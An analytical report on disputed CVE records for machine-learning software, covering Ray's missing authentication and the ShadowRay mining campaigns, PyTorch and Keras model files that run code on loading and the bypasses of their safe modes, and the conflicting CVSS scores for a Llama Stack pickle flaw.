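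Attackers in the first campaign mainly used the victims' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo also found database passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Slack and Stripe on the compromised machines. Anyscale told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, none of its customers had reported related malicious activity, but this is little evidence about people who run the free version themselves.

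Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and offered a program that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports. The program did not add a login, although TechTarget called it an authentication tool. Anyscale warned that it could miss an open port if a firewall redirected traffic from a different port number.

In the second campaign, a group using the name IronErn440 used Ray's own scheduling features to run mining software on every machine in a cluster. The attackers also used compromised clusters to search for new victims. The software hosting site GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025, and they moved to its competitor GitHub five days later. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account within two hours. Renting the machines in one compromised cluster would have cost more than $3 million a year.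 On another server, the attackers could reach 240 gigabytes of source code, models and data.

Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that "a portion" of the exposed servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but did not say how many. They wrote only that many of the exposed servers belonged to startups and research labs, whereas SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reported that many such servers had been compromised. The growth in exposure is also uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz called it tenfold in one place, but a rise from a few thousand servers to 230,000 would be much larger.

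Both sides of the dispute can use this evidence. Lumelsky and Elbaz agree with Anyscale that Ray is safe on a trusted network, and write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". But even if many of the 200,000 servers were decoys, by 2025 a large number of customers were running Ray in the way its developers had told them not to, so Anyscale's threat model was a poor description of their actual use.

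### Hidden from databases and left out of the KEV catalog

A disputed CVE record stays valid, but some of the databases that scanners rely on, including Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV), hid the record for Ray. Leitschuh (2025), in *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories*, explained that OSV imported records automatically and treated every disputed one as withdrawn. A tool that used OSV's data would not alert a customer to the flaw in Ray.

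Andrew Pollock, who wrote the import program, said it was designed to avoid false alarms and acknowledged that the mistake came from confusing disputed records with rejected ones. Oligo had noticed in March 2024 that the Ray flaw was missing and had asked OSV why. Leitschuh raised the problem again in August and September 2025, and the OSV team then changed one line of code, which restored between 500 and 600 records. GitHub's database of security advisories had the same problem with the Ray flaw, and Leitschuh submitted a correction there too.

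Since the correction, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is visible again, shows the flaw's score, and marks it as disputed. However, it lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, because the CVE record lists only those two. Every version before 2.52.0 lacked a login, so a scanner that compares exact version numbers could still miss a cluster running version 2.40, for example.

It is hard to know how much harm the missing alerts caused, because none of the published accounts identifies a victim who relied on OSV and would have acted on an alert. An alert might have prompted customers to check their firewalls, but it would not have given them a fixed version to install.

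According to Leitschuh, CISA left the first Ray flaw out of its KEV catalog because Anyscale had not issued a patch, and the agency adds a flaw only when affected organisations have a clear action to take. CISA (2026) requires a CVE ID, evidence of exploitation and "clear mitigation guidance". VulnCheck, which does not require a remedy for its own list of exploited flaws, added the Ray flaw in August 2024.

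CISA could arguably have listed the flaw too, since putting a cluster behind a firewall is a clear action and Anyscale's documentation recommended it. Since version 2.52.0, customers have also been able to switch on a login, which makes the lack of a clear action a weaker reason for leaving the flaw out. Another obstacle may have been CISA's assessment of 29 March 2024, three days after Oligo's report, which recorded only that demonstration code for an attack existed. The CVE record still contains that assessment.

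Anyscale refused to treat the missing login as a vulnerability, so there was no patch. Without a patch, the flaw did not get a KEV listing and the deadline that listing sets for US agencies, even though attackers were using it.

### The second record and its rejection

Saglam (2025) announced Ray's new login on 21 November 2025 in a post on Anyscale's blog, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. When the login is on, Ray refuses any request that lacks the cluster's token. Ray's *Token Authentication* listed "disabled" as the default, so customers had to opt in, although Saglam wrote that the login would first ship "as an opt-out" and later become the default for all clusters.

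Leitschuh reported this default as a vulnerability, and VulnCheck assigned CVE-2025-34351. According to VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, anyone with network access could still run code on a cluster unless the customer had turned on the login, and Anyscale planned to change the default.

VulnCheck withdrew the record less than six days after publishing it, at the request of MITRE as Top-Level Root. By comparison, MITRE later took months over the curl dispute. The only reason given in the original rejection notice, which the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) keeps, was that the record "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model." A week later VulnCheck added that the record conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), a copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's computer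 incident response centre, names the older record as its replacement.

These two reasons are hard to reconcile. If Anyscale's security model means there is no vulnerability, the older record should not exist either, because Anyscale made the same argument against it. If the new record duplicated the old one, both described the same vulnerability, and people could keep disputing it under the older ID.

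The second reason is better. The new record concerned a login that was switched off rather than one that did not exist, but the attack was the same and one change would fix both. Two IDs for one flaw would confuse customers. MITRE could have added version 2.52.0 to the older record's list of affected versions, but when it last updated that record, on 17 December 2025, the list still contained only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A note in the description says that customers with version 2.52.0 or later "can choose to use token authentication", but it does not say that the login is off unless they do. The rejection removed the only record that listed 2.52.0 as affected by the missing login.

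### The rejection under the old and new rules

Version 4.1.0 of the CVE rules, in force at the time, recommended treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities and made no exception for a supplier's security model. MITRE could have argued that the default was secure on the kind of network Anyscale designed Ray for. But the rejection notice does not explain why Anyscale's security model should outweigh the recommendation.

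The CVE Program cannot apply the August 2026 wording retroactively to this case, but the new clauses show how a CNA might decide a similar one now.

VulnCheck's score assumed that an attacker needed no password, no help from a victim and no special conditions, which fits 4.1.3.3, the clause on defaults that allow direct exploitation. But the attacker also has to reach the dashboard, and whether that is possible by default depends on how the customer installs Ray. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package* (2026), an advisory about a later flaw, gives an example in which the user opens the dashboard to the network, apparently by choice, by starting Ray with an extra option. Other customers could expose it without making an unusual choice of their own. Oligo found that many ready-made deployment templates left the dashboard open to every network connection,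 and reported that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, encouraged people to expose it.

Anyscale's best argument comes from 4.1.3.4, the exception for widely known and consistently well-documented defaults, but the exception probably should not apply. Ray's security page was clear, and by November 2025 the press had covered two attack campaigns. But the documentation was not consistent if the Kubernetes guide encouraged exposure, and Saglam's use of "opt-out" could also have led readers to think that version 2.52.0 protected them automatically. The default also may not have been widely known. The industry experts Oligo consulted in 2024 had not heard of the Jobs API or the CVE, and the number of exposed servers suggests that many customers still did not understand the danger a year and a half later.

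Clause 4.1.3.6 covers suppliers that change a default to address a vulnerability. It would not have settled the case in December 2025, when Anyscale had only announced a plan. Ray's maintainers have since changed the default, which helps Leitschuh's side. But Anyscale has presented the login as an additional layer of protection rather than a fix for a vulnerability, so it could argue that the clause does not apply.

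Overall, the new rules favour treating the default as a vulnerability, especially for clusters that customers set up by following guides that exposed the dashboard. A new report about the same default might still be rejected as a duplicate of CVE-2023-48022.

### The third record: an attack through the browser

The third flaw affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers. According to the CVE Program's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), visiting a malicious website or being shown a malicious advertisement was enough to let the page send a job through the developer's browser to Ray on the same machine.

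Browsers normally limit how a website can communicate with programs on a visitor's computer. The attack got around this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a local program as part of the attacker's site. To block requests from browsers, Ray checked the User-Agent header, which identifies the program sending a request, but a web page could change that header in Firefox and Safari.

Ray's maintainers accepted this flaw and fixed it in version 2.52.0. Anyscale's earlier argument does not work here, because the developer could have kept Ray off every untrusted network and still been attacked. The maintainers had also tried to block browsers, which showed that they did not intend web pages to submit jobs, so the attack broke their own policy.

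CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw but did not say how.

Version 2.52.0 closed this route through the browser but did not turn on the login, so a cluster exposed to the internet would still run strangers' jobs. An agency could therefore comply with CISA's order and remain open to the attack used in both ShadowRay campaigns.

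Another record shows how much a CVE record depends on whether the supplier accepts the flaw. CVE-2026-27482, disclosed in February 2026, described a flaw that let a web page delete jobs or shut down services. According to Snyk, the attack worked only when the login was off and the dashboard was reachable, and Ray's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.54.0. The login was still off by default then. Less than three months earlier, MITRE had asked VulnCheck to reject CVE-2025-34351, which also described an attack that worked only when the login was off but let the attacker do far more than delete jobs.

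### Ray's login today

Ray's maintainers first introduced the login but left it off by default. More than seven months later, they turned it on by default in version 2.56.1, which came out in July 2026, according to NewReleases' *ray-project/ray ray-2.56.1*.

| Ray version | Login when the user changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Does not exist |
| 2.52.0 to 2.58 | Off |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On for most local clusters, off for others |
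| 2.61 onwards | On for all clusters |

In version 2.59, a script that starts a new cluster on the user's own machine creates a token and turns on the login automatically. But if someone starts a head node from the command line and no token exists on the machine, Ray starts without a login and displays a warning.

Version 2.61 closes this gap. According to Ray's documentation for that version, a head node will not start without a token. Customers can still run a cluster without a login, but they have to explicitly disable the login on every machine, and Ray then warns that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it.

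This change also strengthens Anyscale's position in future disputes. From version 2.61, a cluster has no login only if an authorised user has switched it off despite a clear warning. Under 4.1.3.5, a CNA should not treat that choice as a vulnerability. Customers who keep an older version still have to switch on the login themselves or, before version 2.52.0, rely entirely on their network for protection.

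## PyTorch and Keras: model files that run code when opened

Unlike Ray's users, who know they are sending code to run, people who download a trained model usually expect only data, mainly the weights. But in several common formats, a model file can also contain code that runs when the model is loaded. An attacker who persuades someone to open such a file can run commands on that person's machine.

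For years, the developers of machine learning frameworks said that a model is a program, so users should open only models they trust. PyTorch and Keras, two of the most popular frameworks, then added settings meant to make opening a file safer. After researchers found ways around those settings, the developers' earlier position was no longer adequate, because a user could follow the framework's own advice and still lose control of their machine.

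### How a model file can carry code

Programs save their working data by serialising it, or turning it into a file, and rebuild it later by deserialising the file. Deserialisation is unsafe if whoever made the file can choose what code runs during the rebuilding.

Python, the language most machine learning developers use, comes with a serialisation tool called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Most of them create simple items such as numbers and lists, but others fetch a function by name from any library on the computer and run it on values from the file. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025), this lets pickle save almost any Python object, which helped make it popular with PyTorch and other frameworks. It also lets an attacker's file fetch a function that runs operating system commands. The attack happens while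 the file is loading, before the user runs the model.

Keras files can carry code in a different way. A Keras model consists of layers, each performing one step of the calculation. Keras supplies most kinds of layer ready-made, but a Lambda layer holds Python code that the model's developer wrote, for example to rescale images. Keras saves this code with the model so that the layer still works on another machine. An attacker could use a Lambda layer to copy the user's passwords.

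Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, released a format called Safetensors in 2022 that stores only weights, so opening a file doesn't run code. But the weights are useless without the program that defines the model's structure, and users who download that program from a stranger still risk running malicious code.

### "Models are programs"

TensorFlow is a Google framework closely tied to Keras. Its security policy treats using an untrusted model as "equivalent to running untrusted code" and advises users to open such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. TensorFlow's developers recognise issues as vulnerabilities "only when they occur in scenarios that we outline as safe", and opening an untrusted model is not one of them.

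The *Security Policy* supplied with PyTorch 2.6.0 likewise warns that "Pytorch models are programs". The warning is in a section on using PyTorch securely, and the policy says PyTorch's developers consider "none of the topics" in that section to be vulnerabilities.

Keras's *Security Policy* (2023) asks researchers to report flaws privately and give the project's volunteers 90 days to fix them. It has no list of exclusions, so a researcher who wanted to know whether a malicious Keras model counted as a vulnerability had to look at TensorFlow's policy.

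It is reasonable to treat models as programs, because a framework has to perform whatever calculation a model describes and cannot easily distinguish a useful custom step from a harmful one. People don't request a CVE ID for Python when it runs a malicious script, because running scripts is its purpose. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's security team, which told the researchers that a truly safe mode in Python "isn't really possible" because "models are code".

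However, many users do not think of a model as a script, as CERT/CC pointed out in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), its note on CVE-2024-3660. Before version 2.13, Keras ran the code in a Lambda layer without any check. Google held that this was not a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation covered the danger well enough. CERT/CC published a CVE record anyway so that users could act on it by upgrading to version 2.13 or later.

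CERT/CC distinguished TensorFlow's explicit security policy from the implicit one that users assume. Machine learning had attracted many new developers, who might expect a model opened with a trusted library to run only that library's code, and to make predictions without doing anything else, such as contacting a network. CERT/CC urged framework developers to make their written policies and software match these assumptions. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes the word "implicit", which supports this reasoning.

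PyTorch's distributed computing code lets several machines share the work of training or running a model. PyTorch's policy describes this code as "intended for internal communication only" and warns that it accepts connections from anywhere and runs whatever work it receives. A researcher nevertheless reported unsafe deserialisation in one part of it, in versions up to 2.3.1. The report received the ID CVE-2024-7804 and a score of 9.8, according to a list kept by the security company Corgea. GitLab's advisory database now marks the advisory as withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

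A withdrawn advisory does not by itself withdraw the CVE ID, but it can stop some tools from alerting users. PyTorch's defence resembles Anyscale's defence of Ray, and customers who leave the code open to a network face much the same danger. PyTorch had a stronger case than Google had over Keras, because its policy described the exact behaviour and no setting suggested that the code could safely handle strangers' data. The people affected also differed, since developers have to build a program around the distributed code before it can harm them, whereas a beginner may open a downloaded model on the first day.

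### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch users open a saved model with the *torch.load* function. In November 2022, PyTorch 1.13 added a weights-only setting to it. With this setting, PyTorch still reads pickle files but permits only a short list of functions that it needs to rebuild weights and other simple data. If a file calls for any other function, the load fails.

PyTorch's policy described this mode as "secure to our knowledge", though it noted that Safetensors had a smaller attack surface. It also told users never to open an untrusted file with the mode off, so in effect it advised them on how to open such files.

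CVE-2025-32434, published on 18 April 2025, describes a flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loading. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a malicious file could run commands even with this protection switched on. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier and was fixed in version 2.6.0. In the advisory, the person who reported it relied on PyTorch's documentation to argue that everyone knew the ordinary mode was unsafe and would therefore use the weights-only mode for protection.

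Weights-only loading was off by default in all the affected versions, so an attack through this flaw required a non-default setting. That is often a supplier's best argument against a vulnerability report. But users had turned this setting on for safety, as PyTorch recommended, and those who left it off were already exposed to any malicious pickle file.

The flaw's score of 9.3 is calculated as if the victim did not have to do anything, although somebody has to open the file. PyTorch's next weights-only flaw, CVE-2026-24747, has a score of 8.8, which takes the victim's action into account.

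Version 2.6 also made weights-only loading the default. PyTorch's developers announced this in *BC-Breaking Change*, which called ordinary pickle loading "inherently unsafe" and mentioned an intern at ByteDance who had attacked large computing clusters. The developers had warned users since version 2.4 because the new default would stop some existing programs from working.

In October 2025, PyTorch's developers qualified their promise by changing the security policy and documentation to describe the limitations of weights-only loading. The current *torch.load* page shows this mode as the default but includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

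CVE-2026-24747 followed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory despite weights-only loading, which might let the attacker run code. PyTorch published an advisory and fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, so its developers still treated a failure of weights-only loading as a vulnerability after documenting the mode's limits. The Linux distribution Debian classed the flaw as a "Minor issue" and left the PyTorch packages in two of its stable releases vulnerable.

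### Keras's safe mode

Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, a setting that is on by default. It blocks Lambda layers that contain Python code, but only in files in the newer *.keras* format. These files describe the model's layers in text, which Keras turns back into Python objects.

| CVE ID | What users could expect | What failed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3660 | No protection, because safe mode did not exist | Keras ran any code in a Lambda layer | 2.13 |
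| CVE-2025-1550 | Safe mode blocks unsafe Lambda layers | A file could name functions outside Keras for Keras to run | 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Keras also limits which functions a file can name | A file could misuse Keras's own functions to overwrite files or switch safe mode off | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | The setting appears to work for older *.h5* files, although the documentation excludes them | Keras ignored the setting without a warning | 3.11.3 |

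Digregorio and colleagues found CVE-2025-1550. Their attack did not use a Lambda layer, so on a narrow reading of the documentation, safe mode had worked as described. But the documentation also warned that loading a file with safe mode off could run arbitrary code. Most readers would infer that this could not happen with safe mode on, as the setting's name also suggests. Google, the CNA for these Keras flaws, assigned the vulnerability an ID.

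Keras's developers responded with an allowlist, a list of trusted sources from which a file could request functions. Most of these sources were parts of Keras itself, and attackers could misuse some of Keras's own functions. In March, the software security company JFrog (2025) described a way to get past safe mode, and Digregorio and colleagues independently reported a similar attack. OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) dates the resulting record to 11 August. Attackers could exploit the flaw in the default configuration, and the victim only had to open the file. Google assigned a separate ID, CVE-2025-9906, because a file could also use Keras's functions to switch off safe mode.

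The clearest disagreement was over the flaw in older files. When a user opened an *.h5* file with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting and ran any code in the file. According to the documentation, safe mode applied only to the newer format. In the advisory for CVE-2025-9905 (2025), the researcher accepted that the behaviour was "somehow intentional" but objected that Keras gave no warning. The researcher asked several colleagues who were security specialists, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

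Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability. According to Digregorio and colleagues, it marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, a protection meant to withstand attack. The team conceded that "safe_mode" was "maybe a poor name" and said that Keras's developers might disagree, which they did. Because the researchers persisted after the first refusal, version 3.11.3 extended safe mode to the older files and Google, as the CNA, assigned the ID.

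A CNA judging the *.h5* case under the August 2026 rules would have to weigh the documented limit against clause 4.1.3.2, which covers defaults with surprising security effects. Safe mode was on by default but had no effect on *.h5* files, and this surprised even specialists who had read the manual. That favours assigning a CVE ID, although the evidence of surprise comes from a handful of the researcher's colleagues.

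Later records still treat safe mode as a promise:

- **CVE-2026-1462**, published in April 2026, concerns a TensorFlow model hidden inside a Keras file. OSV's copy of the record describes the attack as bypassing "the security guarantees of safe_mode".
- **CVE-2026-12481** concerns programs that call certain Keras functions directly without specifying safe mode. The advisory explains that Keras treated the missing setting as if the user had switched safe mode off.
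- **CVE-2026-12484**, published in July 2026, involves a Keras function that opens PyTorch data with weights-only loading off. The advisory objects that users do not have to opt in to this unsafe behaviour.

### Does adding a safe mode create a promise?

The PyTorch and Keras cases support the argument that a malicious file that runs commands violates an explicit policy only if the supplier has promised protection from untrusted files, for example by telling users that a setting will stop malicious ones. The damage to the user's machine is the same without that promise, but a user who relied on it took a risk that the supplier had described as safe.

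A survey by Digregorio and colleagues suggests that these settings change how people judge the risk. The 53 respondents, who had all shared or loaded models, saw short programs that opened a model with the protective setting on or off, and said how comfortable they would feel running each one.

| | Keras, safe mode off | Keras, safe mode on | PyTorch, weights-only off | PyTorch, weights-only on |
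|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average comfort out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| People worried that the file could run code | 44 | 8 | 28 | 13 |

The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and professional contacts, but the change for Keras was still very large. The change was smaller for PyTorch, perhaps because "weights only" sounds less reassuring than "safe", or because the researchers told participants that the weights-only program needed separate code to define the model.

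Suppliers could object that this argument penalises them for adding protections. TensorFlow's SavedModel format has no safe mode, and its developers can answer a report about a malicious file by pointing to their policy. Keras added a safe mode and then received at least seven CVE records for ways around it or gaps in it. A supplier that wanted few CVE records might offer no protection, or describe it too vaguely to be held to it.

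CVE-2024-3660 strengthens this objection. CERT/CC published the record after Keras 2.13 had added safe mode, and the record covers the versions without safe mode. Clause 4.1.3.6 of the current CVE rules could likewise count against a supplier that makes its default safer.

The obligations can also spread to other parts of a product. In March 2026, *Submit #774681* (ez-lbz, 2026) reported a flaw in PyTorch's loader for *.pt2* files, a separate format for exported models. It complained that the loader had no secure option and could fall back on ordinary pickle loading. PyTorch had made no promise about this loader, but the flaw still received a record, CVE-2026-4538. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) notes that PyTorch had not responded to the report. A user who knows that *torch.load* blocks dangerous files by default could reasonably expect the *.pt2* loader to do the same.

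But this case and CVE-2024-3660 also show that making no claim about safety does not reliably protect a supplier. Both products received CVE records because they had no safe mode. A supplier that removed its safe mode would lose a protection and might still face reports based on what users expect.

Another problem with the objection is that a CVE record is meant to tell users that they need to update, not to punish the supplier. The users who most need to know are those who opened untrusted files because they relied on the safe mode. Without a record, they would keep trusting a protection that attackers could bypass. A record does harm the supplier's reputation, but customers could reduce that harm by not treating a low number of CVE records as proof of security.

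Suppliers can also make narrower promises. The name "block Lambda code" would have misled fewer people than "safe mode", and an error message for *.h5* files would have prevented the misunderstanding behind CVE-2025-9905. A general warning never to open untrusted files is less convincing alongside a setting that blocks malicious code, because that setting would be of little use if every file were trustworthy.

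### How often people open risky files

Several studies have counted how many popular models use pickle, but no study has measured how often people open model files from strangers. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file. People downloaded these repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month, up from 500 million about two years earlier, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Many also offered a Safetensors version, so the number of times people opened a pickle file is unknown. Repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month.

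Pickle is much less common in newer models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. This figure is not directly comparable with the 44.9% reported by Kellas and colleagues, who included older repositories and identified formats only by file name. Older models can stay popular for years, and some new ones still use pickle. The most popular pickle file in the newer sample came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

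Most of these files are harmless, and users have more reason to trust a well-known publisher than a stranger. Hugging Face labelled only 21 of the files in the newer sample unsafe, but its labels can be wrong. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, a scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious files in the Skops format, with Hugging Face's permission. None of the site's scanners supported that format, and Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe". In their survey, 39 of the 53 participants said that a site with scanners would make them more comfortable about loading a model.

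Safer defaults protect only people who install the versions that include them. Digregorio and colleagues found that even after Keras 3.9 fixed the first safe-mode flaw, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones. PyTorch has also continued to change its defaults. Its *torch.hub* feature, which downloads models together with their code, used to show only a warning before running code from untrusted repositories. Since version 2.11, released in March 2026, it asks the user to confirm first.

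These defaults should strengthen PyTorch's position in future disputes. Under clause 4.1.3.5, a CNA should not treat it as a vulnerability if a user switches off weights-only loading despite a clear warning. But some libraries built on PyTorch switch it off themselves, because it rejects some models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained a model that weights-only loading would reject. The text-analysis library flair switches off the protection whenever it opens a model. A flair user who opens a malicious file has not changed any setting, so flair's developers could not blame the user's configuration, and PyTorch's developers could reasonably say that flair made the decision.

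## One Llama Stack flaw with two severity scores

Pickle is also dangerous when programs use it to exchange messages, because the sender can choose what code the receiving program runs. Llama Stack, Meta's open-source framework for building applications on its Llama models, used pickle this way until October 2024. Meta agreed that this was a vulnerability and fixed it in 11 days. The flaw, CVE-2024-50050, has a severity score of 6.3 (Medium) in the US government's database, but Snyk, a security tools company, rates it above 9 (Critical).

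Severity scores affect how quickly customers act. A supplier that accepts a CVE ID can still argue for a low score on the grounds that an attack needs unusual settings.

### The flaw and Meta's fix

Llama Stack lets developers choose which software runs the model. In the default option, Meta Reference, processes exchanged messages through a socket, a point where a program receives data. According to Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*, a function in the pyzmq library automatically opened these messages with pickle. Anyone who could reach the socket could therefore run code on the server. Developers who had chosen another option, such as AWS Bedrock, were not affected.

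Pyzmq's maintainer agreed that the function was unsafe for untrusted data but held Meta responsible, because Meta had chosen to use it on an open socket. The maintainers still added a clear warning to the documentation and rewrote their examples to use signed messages. The CVE record names only Llama Stack.

Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September 2024, and Meta released the fix in version 0.0.41 on 10 October. The fix replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that carries only data. Meta, which is a CNA, published the CVE record on 23 October.

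GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) shows that Meta identified the fix by a 40-character revision ID instead of the version number, 0.0.41. A scanner that compares version numbers cannot tell from that ID whether 0.0.40 predates the fix. Meta also left a severity score out of the record.

### Who gave which score

Oligo attributed the 6.3 score to Meta, but the change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) shows that CISA added it on 24 October 2024, the day after Meta published the record.

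Snyk scored the flaw 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0 and 9.8 under version 3.1. CISA scored it 6.3 under version 3.1, so that score is best compared with Snyk's 9.8. A CVSS score comes from a vector, a short code that records the analyst's rating for each metric. Only one combination of base metric ratings in version 3.1 produces 9.8, so Snyk's ratings must be the ones in the last column below.

| Metric | What it measures | CISA (3.1) | Snyk (3.1) |
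|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low | Low |
| **Privileges Required (PR)** | The access an attacker needs beforehand | **Low** | **None** |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something | None | None |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses into a separately protected system | Unchanged | Unchanged |
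| **Confidentiality (C)** | Loss of secrecy | **Low** | **High** |
| **Integrity (I)** | Unauthorised changes | **Low** | **High** |
| **Availability (A)** | Loss of service | **Low** | **High** |
| Score | | 6.3 | 9.8 |

A vector abbreviates these answers in the same order, so CISA's begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:L and Snyk's begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N. The vector in Ray's first CVE record is the same as Snyk's.

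Snyk's answers fit the flaw better. A rating of low for required privileges would mean the attacker needed something like an ordinary user account, but Oligo described a socket that anyone could write to. A rating of low for impact would mean the attacker gained only limited access to data and could not shut the service down, but someone who can run code of their choice can usually get wider access to data and shut the service down.

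CISA's score also conflicts with another part of its entry. In a separate assessment recorded the same day, CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as "total". *Vulnrichment*, CISA's guide to its additions to CVE records, explains this rating as total control over the affected software.

The record does not include CISA's reasons. CISA may have assumed that an attacker would already need some access to the server, because the socket was meant for internal messages and Oligo's demonstration attacked it from the same machine. Under that assumption, the attack vector should arguably have been Local, but CISA chose Network.

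### The formula and three worked scores

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. In version 3.1, the base score adds a number for impact to a number for exploitability, or how easy the attack is. When the scope is unchanged, as it is here, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the calculation as:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
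- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, so is the score. Each answer stands for a fixed number:

| Metric | Values when the scope is unchanged, lowest first |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Physical 0.2, Local 0.55, Adjacent 0.62, Network 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity | High 0.44, Low 0.77 |
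| Privileges Required | High 0.27, Low 0.62, None 0.85 |
| User Interaction | Required 0.62, None 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | None 0, Low 0.22, High 0.56 |

The next table shows the calculations for CISA's vector, Snyk's vector (which is the same as Ray's), and a version of Snyk's vector in which the attacker must be on an adjacent network, such as the same local network or a restricted private one.

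| | CISA on Llama Stack | Snyk on Llama Stack, and Ray | The same, adjacent network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³) = 3.37 | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84 |
| Sum | 6.21 | 9.76 | 8.71 |
| Score | **6.3** | **9.8** | **8.8** |

Most of the gap between CISA's and Snyk's scores comes from impact. If CISA had rated all three impacts High, in line with "total", and left privileges unchanged, its score would have been 8.8. If it had changed only privileges to None, its score would have been 7.3.

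FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands and then, with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, adjusted the numbers in the formula until its scores roughly matched those bands. The numbers therefore do not measure anything directly. The group accepted errors of up to 0.5, so a flaw it considered High could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A difference of a few tenths means little, but 3.5 points is far outside that tolerance.

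### Attacks that need a particular setting

Under FIRST's specification for CVSS version 3.1, if an attack works only in a specific configuration, analysts should score the product as if it were configured that way, no matter how common that configuration is. A flaw in Fernbox's optional image viewer would get the same base score whether one customer had switched the viewer on or all of them had.

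FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for the same version adds that the configuration must be reasonable. A configuration is unreasonable if it would "deliberately place the target in a vulnerable state", for example by disabling security features, or if it conflicts with the supplier's documented guidance, for example by using a non-default setting that the supplier says nobody should ever use.

This limit resembles the CVE Program's clause 4.1.3.5, which covers well-documented changes made by authorised users. Both would favour the supplier if a customer turned on Fernbox's test mode on a public server or turned off the login in the latest versions of Ray.

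Ray's first record is harder to judge. Anyscale could argue that the analyst should not have assumed a cluster exposed to the internet, because that conflicted with its documented guidance. But customers had no login to disable before Ray 2.52.0, and an attack did not require exposure to the internet. Under CVSS 3.1, analysts should choose Network even when the attacker has to be inside a company's own network, so a supplier cannot get the base score reduced to 8.8 just by advising customers to use a private network. FIRST left the sentence about company networks out of CVSS 4.0, which may make a rating of Adjacent easier to defend.

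CVSS version 3.1 also counts only the access an attacker gains from the flaw. Anyscale holds that everyone who can reach a cluster is allowed to run code on it. On that view, another way to run code would score zero, though this reasoning does not apply to the missing login. CVSS cannot settle such a dispute, because the analyst has to decide who is supposed to have access before calculating the score.

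The *User Guide* treats libraries differently, because their developers cannot know how other programs will use them. It advises analysts to score "the reasonable worst-case implementation scenario" and explain their assumptions. The 9.3 score for PyTorch's first weights-only flaw rests on the assumption that no victim has to act. This advice could justify that score, because a service built on PyTorch might open uploaded models automatically.

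A supplier can also publish separate scores for different versions or platforms, as long as it states which one each score applies to. If it publishes only one score, it must use the highest. Suppliers can therefore show that a flaw is less serious in some installations without understating its severity in others.

### Attack Requirements in version 4.0

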